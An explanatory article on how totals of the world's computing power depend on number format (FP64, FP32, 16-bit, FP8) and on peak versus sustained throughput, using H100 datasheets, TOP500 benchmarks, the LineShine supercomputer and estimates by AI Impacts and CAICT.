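# Numeric precision and peak versus sustained throughput in counting the world's computing power

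## Operations, number formats, and peak and sustained speed

The world's computing power is the combined speed of its processors, usually measured in arithmetic operations per second. Researchers estimate it to compare countries, to follow the growth of the computer industry, and more recently to judge what share of the world's hardware goes into training a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. Published totals differ by factors of ten to a thousand, partly because nobody knows exactly how many machines exist and partly because researchers use different counting rules. A processor does far more calculations per second on numbers stored in fewer bits, and real programs rarely run at the speed in the manufacturer's specification, so estimates for the same machine can differ widely depending on the number format and whether they use peak or sustained speed.

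### FLOP and FLOP/s

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that a computer holds in a binary form of scientific notation. FLOP measures a quantity of work, such as the size of a training run. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate, such as the speed of a chip. Many authors write "FLOPS" for both, so the reader has to tell from context which they mean. The usual prefixes are tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18). The petaFLOP/s-day, a common unit, measures a quantity of work even though its name contains a rate. It is the work a machine does in a day at one petaFLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

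Most heavy numerical work consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. For example, a neural network layer with N inputs and M outputs needs N × M multiplications and about as many additions. Processors therefore combine the two steps in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which by convention counts as two operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI, follows this convention because chip makers use it in their peak figures, and warns that some software for measuring programs counts a multiply-add as one operation. Mixing the two conventions causes a factor-of-two error, even when the precision is the same.

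### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits and fraction bits. The exponent bits set the range, or how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits set the accuracy, or how closely spaced neighbouring numbers are.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Decimal digits of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 11 | 52 | 1.8 × 10^308 | about 16 |
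| FP32 (single precision) | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 7 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2 to 3 |
| FP16 (half precision) | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 3 |
| FP8, accuracy variant | 4 | 3 | 448 | about 1 |
| FP8, range variant | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | about 1 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | less than 1 |

BF16 and FP16 have the same length but divide their bits differently. BF16 keeps the whole range of FP32 but is less accurate than FP16. FP4 has only fifteen distinct values, so programs that use it store a scale factor for each small block of numbers. INT8 has no exponent and holds the whole numbers from −128 to 127. Arithmetic on it is not floating-point, so its speed is given in OP/s.

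Shorter numbers usually mean more operations per second from the same silicon. The circuit that multiplies two fractions grows roughly with the square of their length, so halving the length more than halves the circuit. Registers and memory can also hold twice as many numbers when each is half as long, and wires can carry twice as many at a time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, FP16 calculations are generally faster than FP32 ones, take less chip area and use half the memory.

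How much speed a chip gains from all this depends on how much area its designers give each format, and lately they have favoured the short ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, compared with every 2.05 to 3.79 years for FP64. At those rates, the ratio of FP16 to FP64 speed grows by roughly 16 to 35 percent a year, so a world total in FP16 grows faster than one in FP64 even if both cover the same chips. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation is slower in FP64 than the Hopper generation before it.

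### Peak throughput

The speed in a specification sheet is a product of three numbers:

peak throughput = number of units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed

NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU from 2022, is the usual reference chip for AI hardware. It has 132 processor blocks, according to NVIDIA's Hot Chips conference slides. Each block contains 128 FP32 units, and each unit completes one multiply-add per cycle. At a clock speed of 1.98 GHz, the formula gives 132 × 128 × 2 × 1.98 × 10^9, or 66.9 teraFLOP/s. NVIDIA's datasheet rounds this to 67.

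Those 128 units are ordinary vector units, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers and need fresh inputs for every multiplication. A matrix unit multiplies small matrices and uses each input several times. NVIDIA introduced its version, the tensor core, in 2017. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the first generation multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers, 32 numbers in all, and added a third matrix, performing 64 multiply-adds per cycle. The H100 has four larger tensor cores in each block, and each core performs 512 FP16 multiply-adds per cycle. At the slightly lower clock speed of 1.83 GHz, the formula gives 989 teraFLOP/s, almost fifteen times the FP32 vector figure.

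The datasheet lists 1,979 instead, with an asterisk to show that the figure assumes sparsity. If at least two of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zero, the tensor core can skip them, and NVIDIA doubles the figure by counting the skipped work as done. Epoch AI treats such figures as relevant only to inference, the running of a finished model, and leaves them out of training estimates. The dense peak, which excludes the doubling, is the safer number to use.

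| H100 (SXM version) | Unit | Dense peak, teraFLOP/s | Sparse figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | vector | 34 | none |
| FP64 | matrix | 67 | none |
| FP32 | vector | 67 | none |
| FP16 and BF16 | matrix | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8 | matrix | 1,979 | 3,958 |
| INT8 (teraOP/s) | matrix | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The PCIe version of the chip, a card for ordinary servers, is about a quarter slower throughout. Even for the SXM version alone, "the speed of an H100" can correctly mean any of the datasheet's figures from 34 to 3,958 trillion operations per second, a 116-fold range.

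### Sustained throughput and how to measure it

Sustained throughput is the speed a machine reaches on an actual program. It falls short of the peak because the arithmetic units spend time waiting. Epoch AI lists the main causes: memory delivers numbers more slowly than the units can use them, chips have to exchange data over a network, and some work does not divide evenly among thousands of units. These causes affect programs to different degrees, so a machine's sustained speed varies from program to program. Most published figures are for three supercomputer benchmarks and one ratio from AI training.

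**HPL**, or High-Performance Linpack, solves a dense system of n linear equations in FP64. Its rules fix the operation count at (2/3)n³ + (3/2)n², and the score is that count divided by the running time. TOP500 (2026), the June edition of a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by HPL score and also gives their theoretical peak. Dense equations suit the hardware well because each number in memory is used in many operations. Among the five fastest machines on the list, HPL scores ranged from 51 percent of peak (Aurora, in Illinois) to 82 percent (JUPITER Booster, in Germany).

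**HPL-MxP** also solves a dense system to FP64 accuracy, but it does most of the work, factoring the matrix, in a shorter format. It then refines the answer in FP64 until it meets HPL's own accuracy test. The benchmark's *Rules*, which use its former name, HPL-AI, also specify an easier matrix, with large entries on its diagonal. The score divides HPL's operation count by the shorter running time, so Dongarra and Luszczek, who wrote the benchmark's current description, caution that the result is not in traditional FLOP/s. The technical note *HPL MxP* makes a sharper criticism, that the score mostly reflects the speed of the matrix units in whatever format the programmer picks, because the factorization takes nearly all the time on large problems. Replacing FP16 with FP8 roughly doubled the score. After FP8 entries appeared in late 2025, the organizers set 16 bits as the minimum.

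**HPCG**, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, solves a sparse system, whose matrix is almost entirely zeros. The program fetches each nonzero entry from memory and uses it for only one multiply-add, so memory speed determines the score, which is usually a few percent of peak or less. Much scientific computing resembles HPCG more than HPL. According to *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025), memory bandwidth limits most scientific simulations.

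**Model FLOP utilization**, or MFU, is the standard ratio for AI training. Its numerator is the calculated number of operations the model requires, divided by the measured training time. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is two FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for the forward pass through the network and four for the backward pass, or about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a piece of text). The denominator is the number of chips times the peak speed of each, which depends on the number format. Dividing by an FP8 peak that is twice the 16-bit peak halves the MFU of the same run. Analysts usually rearrange the ratio to estimate a training run's total operations from its hardware, as time × chips × peak × utilization.

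### One machine under every measure

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, shows how much these measures can differ. It runs on LX2 CPUs (general-purpose processors) and has no GPUs. Each LX2 has 304 cores, with a small matrix unit in every core. LineShine entered the TOP500 list at No. 1 in June 2026 and was still first in November (TOP500, 2026). *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, by HPL co-author Jack Dongarra (2026), is the fullest account in English and gives the machine's peaks for four formats and its results on all three benchmarks.

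The peak formula also works for LineShine, which has 22,680 nodes of two processors each, for a total of 13,789,440 cores. Each core runs at 1.55 GHz and completes 64 FP64 multiply-adds per cycle, which count as 128 operations. Multiplying these gives 2.736 exaFLOP/s, the same peak that TOP500 lists. Going from FP64 to FP32 doubles the peak, going to FP16 doubles it again, and going from FP16 to INT8 quadruples it.

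| LineShine | exaFLOP/s | Relative to HPL |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 peak (exaOP/s) | about 40 | 18 |
| FP16 peak | 11 | 5.0 |
| HPL-MxP | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| FP32 peak | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| FP64 peak | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| HPL | 2.198 | 1 |
| AI training in BF16 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| AI training in FP32 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| HPCG | 0.022 | 0.01 |

The HPL figure also illustrates the difference between work and speed. Dongarra gives the problem size as n = 37,647,359, which means about 3.56 × 10^22 FLOP of work. At 2.198 exaFLOP/s, that takes about 16,200 seconds, or four and a half hours. The run reached 80 percent of peak. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, has a higher peak (2.82 exaFLOP/s) but a lower HPL score (1.81), so which supercomputer is fastest depends on whether one compares peak or measured speed.

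LineShine's HPL-MxP score is 3.6 times its HPL score. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) calls this gain comparatively modest and links it to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. The peak speeds support this, since LineShine's FP16 peak is only four times its FP64 peak, whereas the dense FP16 peak of an H100's matrix units is almost fifteen times their FP64 peak.

HPCG ran at 0.8 percent of the FP64 peak because it is limited by how fast the processors can read memory, as a rough calculation shows. Each LX2 processor can read about 4 terabytes per second from its fastest memory. A sparse matrix entry typically occupies twelve bytes, eight for the value and four for its position, and yields two operations. This limits each processor to about 0.67 teraFLOP/s, compared with an arithmetic peak of 60.3, and the whole machine to about 30 petaFLOP/s. The measured speed was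 22 petaFLOP/s, which is still the best HPCG result of any machine. Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, ranks ninth on HPL but third in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranking, with 16 petaFLOP/s, or 3 percent of its peak.

Two groups have trained AI models on 20,480 of LineShine's nodes. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, trained a model that reconstructs compressed satellite images and sustained 1.54 exaFLOP/s in BF16, an MFU of 15.7 percent. That speed is 62 percent of the same nodes' FP64 peak and 4 percent of their INT8 peak. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained a model of the forces between atoms, which needs FP32 for accuracy, and reached 1.2 exaFLOP/s, or 24 percent of the FP32 peak. Both papers also use "peak" for a measured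 speed. Zhang and colleagues use it for the speed of the computation alone, without communication or data loading (2.16 exaFLOP/s), and Zhou and colleagues use it for the speed inside the training loop, without start-up and shutdown. Both measured peaks are several times lower than the theoretical maximum, so confusing the two would understate what the machine can do.

Some of Dongarra's figures are slightly inconsistent. His text gives an HPCG speed of 22.0049 petaFLOP/s, which matches the TOP500 entry, but his comparison table gives 21.019. He reports an INT8 total of 40.2 exaOP/s, but multiplying his 1,920 teraOP/s per node by 22,680 nodes gives 43.5 exaOP/s. His core count of 13,698,720 implies 604 cores per node, but the rest of the report uses 608. He describes the processor once with two compute dies and once with one, and he lists its fast memory as both 32 and 64 gigabytes, though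 64 is the figure for a two-processor node. None of these discrepancies changes a speed by more than 10%.

LineShine's INT8 peak is nearly 2,000 times its HPCG result. The INT8 peak is 16 times the FP64 peak, which is in turn 124 times the HPCG result. On this machine, the gap between peak and sustained speed can therefore matter more than the number format, but only for a program as demanding on memory as HPCG. With HPL as the sustained figure, the FP64 peak is only 1.2 times the sustained speed, and the format matters far more.

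### Coverage, format and speed

Anyone adding up many such machines into a world total has to decide which machines to cover, which number format to count, and whether to use peak or sustained speed. These decisions are independent. Comparing LineShine with one other Chinese machine is enough to show the effect of each.

A count of computing power based on a list or a sales estimate covers only the machines that source includes. Besides LineShine, Zhou and colleagues used a system they call the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, or CNIS, with 45,056 GPU-type accelerators. At their figure of 32.7 teraFLOP/s per accelerator, its FP64 peak is about 1.47 exaFLOP/s, higher than that of JUPITER Booster, which ranks fifth on the TOP500 list. The November edition of TOP500 includes no large Chinese system other than LineShine, so a total based on it omits CNIS, whatever number format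 the total uses.

The ranking of the two machines by peak speed depends on the number format. LineShine has nearly twice the peak of CNIS in FP64, but CNIS has the higher peak in FP16, at about 21 exaFLOP/s to LineShine's 11, because the accelerators in CNIS run fourteen times faster in FP16 than in FP64.

Comparing sustained speed instead of peak speed changes the margin between LineShine and CNIS again. Zhou and colleagues ran the same training program in FP32 on both machines. The LineShine nodes they used have 1.7 times the theoretical FP32 peak of CNIS, but were 1.15 times as fast in the training loop.

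## The case for counting measured double-precision performance

Supercomputing centres have long counted computing power by measured speed on an FP64 benchmark, including only machines whose owners submit results. The total is the sum of the HPL scores on the TOP500 list. It was 19.57 exaFLOP/s in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

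### FP64 as the scientific standard

A computer rounds the result of almost every operation. The relative error of one rounding is at most about 6 × 10^−8 in FP32 and about 1.1 × 10^−16 in FP64. Many scientific problems amplify these errors. For a system of linear equations, the condition number gives the worst-case amplification. If it is 10,000, an FP32 rounding error of 6 × 10^−8 in the input can grow to 6 × 10^−4 in the answer, which leaves about three correct digits, compared with about twelve in FP64.

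*Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024), a survey, estimates that numerical methods in FP32 are accurate to perhaps three or four digits. It reports that scientists usually treat FP64 as the standard because it makes it relatively easy to get robust and accurate results.

Some users choose FP64 out of caution rather than proven need. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026), a study of computers for controlling telescope optics, assumes FP64 because nobody has properly worked out how lower precision would affect the image. The study notes that research on shorter formats could cut the system's memory needs. But a scientist who has not done that research can safely rely only on a machine's FP64 speed, so that is the speed worth counting for this purpose.

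### Measured speed and its defenders

David Bailey's "Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results on Parallel Computers", published in *Supercomputing Review* in 1991, is the classic warning about inflated performance claims. Bailey, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote it as mock advice to researchers with disappointing results. The first trick is to quote only 32-bit results without saying so, and preferably to compare them with other people's 64-bit results. Another is to present the speed of a small part of a program as that of the whole application. A third is to run on part of a machine and project the result to a full system.

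A modern version of Bailey's first trick appears in "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, which holds that GPUs improve much faster than older chips did. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the calculation moves from FP16 down to FP4, so part of the apparent progress comes only from using shorter numbers. They find that the change in precision nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress.

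Counting measured speed also avoids the inflation that comes from using theoretical peaks, which Dongarra has described as speeds that the manufacturer guarantees programs will not exceed. The American supercomputers Frontier and Aurora have theoretical FP64 peaks within 4 percent of each other, but Frontier's HPL score is 34 percent higher. A count based on specifications would treat them as almost equal.

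A benchmark can only do this job if its rules fix the precision. HPL-MxP left the choice open, and Lockwood (2025) reports in *SC'25 recap* that the Japanese institute AIST ran it in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so its ABCI 3.0 computer took sixth and tenth place at the same time. On the June 2026 list, the two results were 2.37 and 1.22 exaFLOP/s.

### How the TOP500 list works

The list began in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Germany. Owners or manufacturers run HPL themselves and submit the result. They may choose the problem size and tune the program, but the rules require FP64 arithmetic throughout. The rules exclude algorithms that reduce the number of multiplications, the mixed-precision method of HPL-MxP, and FP64 emulated on low-precision units, even though, as Lockwood points out, emulation can be just as accurate and much faster.

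TOP500 calls a machine's HPL score Rmax and its theoretical FP64 peak Rpeak. For the ten fastest machines in *Highlights* (2026), TOP500's summary of its June list, Rmax totals 9.86 exaFLOP/s and Rpeak totals 14.25. Counting peak instead of measured speed would therefore raise their total by 44 percent, even though both are FP64 figures. The same ten machines were also the top ten in November, when they made up half of the list's total Rmax.

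| Edition | Summed Rmax, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 5.2 |
| November 2025 | 14.99 |
| June 2026 | 18.74 |
| November 2026 | 19.57 |

The total grew by about 47 percent a year from June 2023 to November 2026, but unevenly. LineShine alone accounts for 59 percent of the net increase in the first half of 2026. If its owners had withheld the result, as other Chinese centres do, the world's measured computing power would have appeared to grow by 10 percent in those months instead of 25. In the second half of the year the total rose by only 4.4 percent, and 27 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history.

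### A world total in FP64

The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a 2023 newsletter article, tries to extend the FP64 count beyond the list. It examines how much the AI boom was adding to the computing power that people could in principle use on one problem. It excludes phones, personal computers and servers in private data centers. It also excludes Google's AI chips, because Google uses most of them for its own services.

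| Part of the estimate | How The Chip Letter arrives at it | FP64, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 machines, June 2023 | sum of HPL scores | 5.2 |
| CPUs in public clouds | 30 million servers at 500 gigaFLOP/s each | 15 |
| GPUs already in public clouds | rough upper estimate | less than 10 |
| H100s shipped in 2023 | 550,000 chips at 26 teraFLOP/s each | 14 |

Together these come to at most about 44 exaFLOP/s, a total the article does not give. Only the first line is a measurement. The article calls its number of cloud servers "a wild guess really", and the H100 line uses the lowest FP64 peak on the datasheet, which is for the vector units of the slower PCIe card. At the peak for the SXM version's matrix units, the same 550,000 chips come to 37 exaFLOP/s.

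The article's AI estimate shows how easily datasheets mislead. It gives each H100 756 teraFLOP/s in "FP32" on the tensor cores, which makes about 400 exaFLOP/s for the year's shipments. On NVIDIA's datasheet, 756 is the figure for TF32, a shortened format with only ten fraction bits, and it includes the doubling for sparse matrices. The dense figure is half that. Even though the article warns that "not all FLOPS are created equal", it counts skipped multiplications by zero as work. An HPL score cannot contain this error, because it is measured in double precision on a dense problem.

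One reader commented that China's official total was already 197 exaFLOP/s, more than four times the sum of The Chip Letter's world figures. China's statisticians use a different counting rule and include many machines that the newsletter leaves out.

### Machines missing from the list

Submitting to the TOP500 is voluntary, and two large groups mostly do not take part. The first is China's supercomputing centres. In November 2018 China had 227 systems on the list, more than any other country. By November 2026 it had 18, against 163 for the United States, as Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports. A year earlier, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class systems but no longer submitted them. Some American centres also stay off the list, including the National Center for Supercomputing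 Applications in Illinois (The Next Platform, 2025).

The gap is much larger for the second group, the owners of AI clusters. The biggest cloud-company machine on the list is Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place with 561 petaFLOP/s. Its core count is consistent with 14,400 H100s, in 1,800 servers of eight, so each chip contributed about 39 teraFLOP/s to the score. At that rate, the whole list's 19.57 exaFLOP/s is equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (Weng Binkai, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips installed worldwide are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The list would therefore amount to around 3 percent of the world's AI hardware, even if every machine on it consisted of H100s. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI's estimate is based on low-precision speed and many of the chips have little or no FP64 hardware.

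AI companies have little reason to change this. An HPL run takes a good deal of tuning, occupies a whole cluster for hours, and is a poor measure of how well the cluster trains models. In *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, Stokel-Walker (2026) calls it a distraction for privately held clusters. According to Weng, the TOP500's organizers also accept that growth has moved to what they call AI factories.

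An analyst could keep FP64 and still cover the missing machines by estimating their HPL scores as, say, 70 percent of their FP64 peaks. But this would replace measurements with guesses, which the convention was supposed to avoid.

### HPL and memory-bound programs

HPL scores are hard to fake, but HPL suits the hardware unusually well. HPCG, a sparse benchmark that also measures FP64 performance, produces very different results on the same machines.

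| System | Rpeak, petaFLOP/s | HPL, petaFLOP/s | HPCG, petaFLOP/s | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821 | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (US) | 2,056 | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 537 | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

El Capitan is 4.1 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 9 percent faster on HPCG. Frontier is three times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but slower on HPCG. For a research group whose programs are limited by memory speed, Fugaku, the oldest of the three, is about as good as El Capitan or Frontier.

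A world total based on HPCG would be much smaller than one based on HPL. The ten best HPCG scores on the June 2026 list add up to 96 petaFLOP/s, while the same ten machines have a combined HPL score of 8,577 petaFLOP/s, 89 times as much. Measured FP64 performance therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. A total based on HPL is closer to the theoretical peak than to what many scientific programs get, so the objection that real programs do not reach peak figures also applies, in part, to HPL.

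The remaining argument for HPL is that all 500 machines have HPL results. Some lack HPCG results, including JUPITER Booster, for which none had been submitted by June.

### The decline of FP64 hardware

The most damaging objection is that chip makers have changed what they build, as NVIDIA's specifications for its main data-center GPUs show. All the figures exclude the doubling from sparsity.

| GPU | Year | FP64 vector, teraFLOP/s | FP64 matrix, teraFLOP/s | 16-bit matrix, teraFLOP/s | 16-bit relative to fastest FP64 |
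|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | none | 125 | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 9.7 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 34 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| B200 | 2024 | 37 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2,250 | about 1,900 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | emulated only | 4,000 | 121 |

From the V100 to the H100, FP64 and 16-bit speed grew together. Over those five years, an FP64 total and a 16-bit total of NVIDIA's best chips would have differed by a factor of about 15 but grown at the same rate. After 2022 the two diverged. The telescope-optics study describes the step from B200 to B300 as a deliberate reallocation of silicon toward low precision. It lists the B200 at "up to 74" teraFLOP/s in FP64, twice NVIDIA's figure for one GPU, but by either figure the B300 is more than 96 percent slower in FP64. Rubin restores most of the vector speed, though a Rubin chip is still slightly slower in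 native FP64 than the 2022 H100. Google's TPUs, designed for neural networks, have no FP64 hardware.

Suppose a company replaces 100,000 H100s with 100,000 B300s. Its 16-bit peak rises from 99 to 225 exaFLOP/s, and its FP64 peak falls from 6.7 to 0.12 exaFLOP/s. If the new GPUs reached 70 percent of that FP64 peak on HPL, without help from the servers' CPUs, the cluster would score about 84 petaFLOP/s and rank between 28th and 50th on the November list. An FP64 total would show the company losing nearly all its computing power, even though it could now train a model about twice as fast.

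This makes FP64 a poor and increasingly misleading measure of AI capacity. A constant conversion factor between FP64 and 16-bit speed would have worked tolerably for chips bought before 2023, but the right factor now depends on which generation of chip each owner bought.

### The reply from the FP64 side

People who want FP64 counted can accept all of that and still say the fall is real. If scientists need double precision and new chips provide less of it, a stagnant total is accurate for science. The usual response is that memory speed mostly limits scientific programs anyway, and that low-precision matrix units can emulate FP64 when a program needs it. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) takes this position furthest, arguing against treating FP64 hardware as essential.

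*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) disputes both halves of that response, using measurements of eleven scientific applications and benchmarks in 47 configurations. Much FP64 work consists of vector operations, sums over long lists, updates of grid points from their neighbours, and sparse algebra. Most of it cannot be rewritten as dense matrix multiplication, the one operation matrix units do quickly. The finding supports keeping native FP64 units in scientific machines, but it also weakens the case for using HPL to count those machines, since HPL is mostly dense matrix multiplication.

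Others defend the list for its continuity. A speaker quoted in HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024) wanted to keep the benchmark because a single measure that goes back decades is useful when growth is this fast, provided people understand what it measures. At the same conference, Erich Strohmaier, one of the TOP500's organizers, used the record to show that supercomputer performance had been growing more slowly since 2017. Such a comparison would be impossible if the numeric format had changed.

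Dongarra, who has done more than anyone to establish HPL, does not claim that it measures computing power in general. In 2013 he and Michael Heroux proposed HPCG because HPL rankings no longer tracked the performance of real applications well. He also co-wrote a recent article on scientific computing in an AI world with Daniel Reed and Dennis Gannon. Reed (2026), in *HPC In An AI World*, summarizes the article's view that benchmarks reflect past and current practice and that the TOP500 in particular is backward-looking. Reed nonetheless calls the AI industry's emphasis on reduced precision worrisome, because scientists have to buy what that industry wants.

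Glenn Lockwood, who worked on AI supercomputers at Microsoft, finds this position ironic. In his notes on Reed's essay, he repeats hearsay that Dongarra was the reason the TOP500 excludes emulated FP64. He objects that the rule rewards a machine for having FP64 circuits when the goal is to solve the equations accurately. If the list allowed emulation, a B300 cluster could score far above its native FP64 peak, and the summed Rmax would jump without anyone installing a new chip. Keeping the rule preserves the comparison with 1993, but the total becomes less and less relevant to the hardware most buyers now want.

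## The case for one single-precision total covering all processors

FP32 is the best format for a total covering every kind of processor, because nearly every CPU and GPU in use can run it. Chips like the B300 would add almost nothing to an FP64 total. Many older CPUs cannot do 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a low-precision total has to leave them out or use their speed in another format. With FP32, an analyst can apply the peak formula to a laptop, a game console, a cloud server and an AI cluster, and add up the results.

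FP32 speed also depends less on chip makers' changing priorities. NVIDIA lists about 75 teraFLOP/s in FP32 for a B300, compared with 67 for an H100, so a company that replaced each H100 with a B300 would see its FP32 peak rise by 12 percent and its FP64 peak fall almost to zero. Anyone tracking the world's hardware over decades may reasonably prefer a measure that changes little when a manufacturer reallocates chip area.

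### Estimates of the whole stock

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published the best-known inventory of the world's information technology in *Science* in 2011. They measured computing in instructions per second, which doesn't specify a number format. According to their 2012 follow-up, as quoted by the research project AI Impacts in *Global computing capacity*, the world's combined capacity grew from 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986 to 1.96 × 10^20 in 2007, or about 81 percent a year. The choice of which devices to include mattered far more than any choice of unit, because by 2007 application-specific processors had 32 times the capacity of general-purpose computers, which contributed only about 6 × 10^18 of the total.

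Instructions do not convert into FLOP at a fixed rate. Some only move or compare numbers, while one vector instruction on a recent server CPU can perform 32 FP32 operations. AI Impacts treats the two units as similar, which is acceptable for a rough estimate but makes the series hard to continue.

AI Impacts made its own estimate of the world's computing power at the end of 2015 from hardware spending. It put the year's purchases at $300 billion to $1,500 billion and the price of the cheapest computing power, on GPUs, at $3 per gigaFLOP/s. Dividing spending by price gives 1 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for one year's purchases, or three times as much if hardware lasts three years. AI Impacts then cut the lower end by a factor of four, because much hardware costs more than the cheapest GPUs and earlier years' purchases were probably smaller. That put it below Hilbert and López's figure for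 2007, which was derived from instructions per second, so AI Impacts raised it to match. The published range runs from that figure, 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, to the 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s derived from GPU prices.

The price method is useful for ruling out large totals. In 2014, Vipul Naik extrapolated from Hilbert and López to a total of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. AI Impacts calculated that even the bottom of that range would cost about $10 trillion a year to maintain, or 13 percent of gross world product. AI Impacts' own range implies growth of only 0 to 25 percent a year after 2007, a slowdown it found surprising and could not explain. The change of unit may partly explain this. AI Impacts now marks the page as out of date.

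Its replacement, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), names a format. For each year it multiplies three quantities:

1. worldwide spending on GPUs, from market research firms;
2. FP32 speed per dollar, from a trend that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted to a dataset of GPUs in 2022;
3. the share of that year's GPUs still working, assuming an average life of six years.

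The sum is 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 3,950 exaFLOP/s. The low estimate, 1,400 exaFLOP/s, uses the price trend for machine-learning GPUs and a three-year life. The high estimate, 7,710 exaFLOP/s, uses the trend for the best-value GPUs and assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works. In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note that the figures probably represent maximum rather than typical performance.

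AI Impacts also added 29 exaFLOP/s for Google's TPUs, measured in BF16, which it considered close enough to FP32 because both formats cover the same range of values. But formats with the same range can run at very different speeds, and an H100 is almost fifteen times faster in BF16 than in FP32. The addition barely affects this total because TPUs make up less than 1 percent of it, but treating BF16 figures as FP32 could badly distort a count limited to AI chips.

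The page then compares the total with the training of PaLM, a Google language model, which took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP over 64 days. That averages 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 0.01 percent of the world's GPU and TPU capacity. The PaLM figure is a sustained speed, reached on chips built for 16-bit arithmetic, while the capacity figure is a theoretical FP32 peak.

Neither of the later estimates covers all processors in FP32, because the 2015 one doesn't specify a format and the 2023 one leaves out CPUs. A reader's comment on the older page suggests how large the consumer share might be. The reader multiplied 4 billion personal devices by 3 gigaFLOP/s to get 12 exaFLOP/s for 2021, after describing such machines as reaching several *tera*FLOP/s. Correcting the prefix gives 12,000 exaFLOP/s, three times AI Impacts' figure for all GPUs. This is surely too high, since many of the devices are phones, but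 an error of a factor of 1,000 is easy to make with so few totals to check against.

### CAICT's count of servers, AI hardware and supercomputers

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, publishes the most regular world total in single precision (FP32). It set out the method in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021).

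1. **Servers.** CAICT takes the number shipped in each of the last six years, multiplies it by the average performance of a server sold that year, and adds up the results. Six years is the usual service life under Chinese asset rules.
2. **AI hardware.** It does the same for AI accelerator chips and converts the result to FP32. More recent editions use shipments of AI servers instead of chips.
3. **Supercomputers.** It adds up the machines on the TOP500 list, with extra data from manufacturers, and converts that total to FP32 too.

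The shipment data come mainly from the market research firms IDC and Gartner. CAICT leaves out personal computers, phones and small devices at the edge of networks. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), a "blue book" on advanced computing, is the latest edition with a world total and covers 2023.

| ExaFLOP/s, FP32 according to CAICT | World, 2020 | World, 2023 | China, 2020 | China, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
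| Servers | 313 | 497 | 77 | 140 |
| AI hardware | 107 | 875 | 56 | 289 |
| Supercomputers | 9 | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 429 | 1,397 | 135 | 435 |

The method has an advantage over a list of benchmark results because it includes machines whose owners publish nothing. It also drops old hardware from the count, though all at once after six years. The world total more than tripled in three years, and AI hardware accounts for four-fifths of the increase. CAICT expects more than 16,000 exaFLOP/s by 2030, with AI hardware supplying over 90 percent.

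CAICT's total is much smaller than AI Impacts', even though both use FP32. The blue book's growth rate of 54 percent implies about 907 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2022, less than a quarter of AI Impacts' central estimate for a few months later. The main reason is that the two totals cover different processors. AI Impacts includes the GPUs in gaming PCs and probably those built into Apple devices, while CAICT includes server CPUs.

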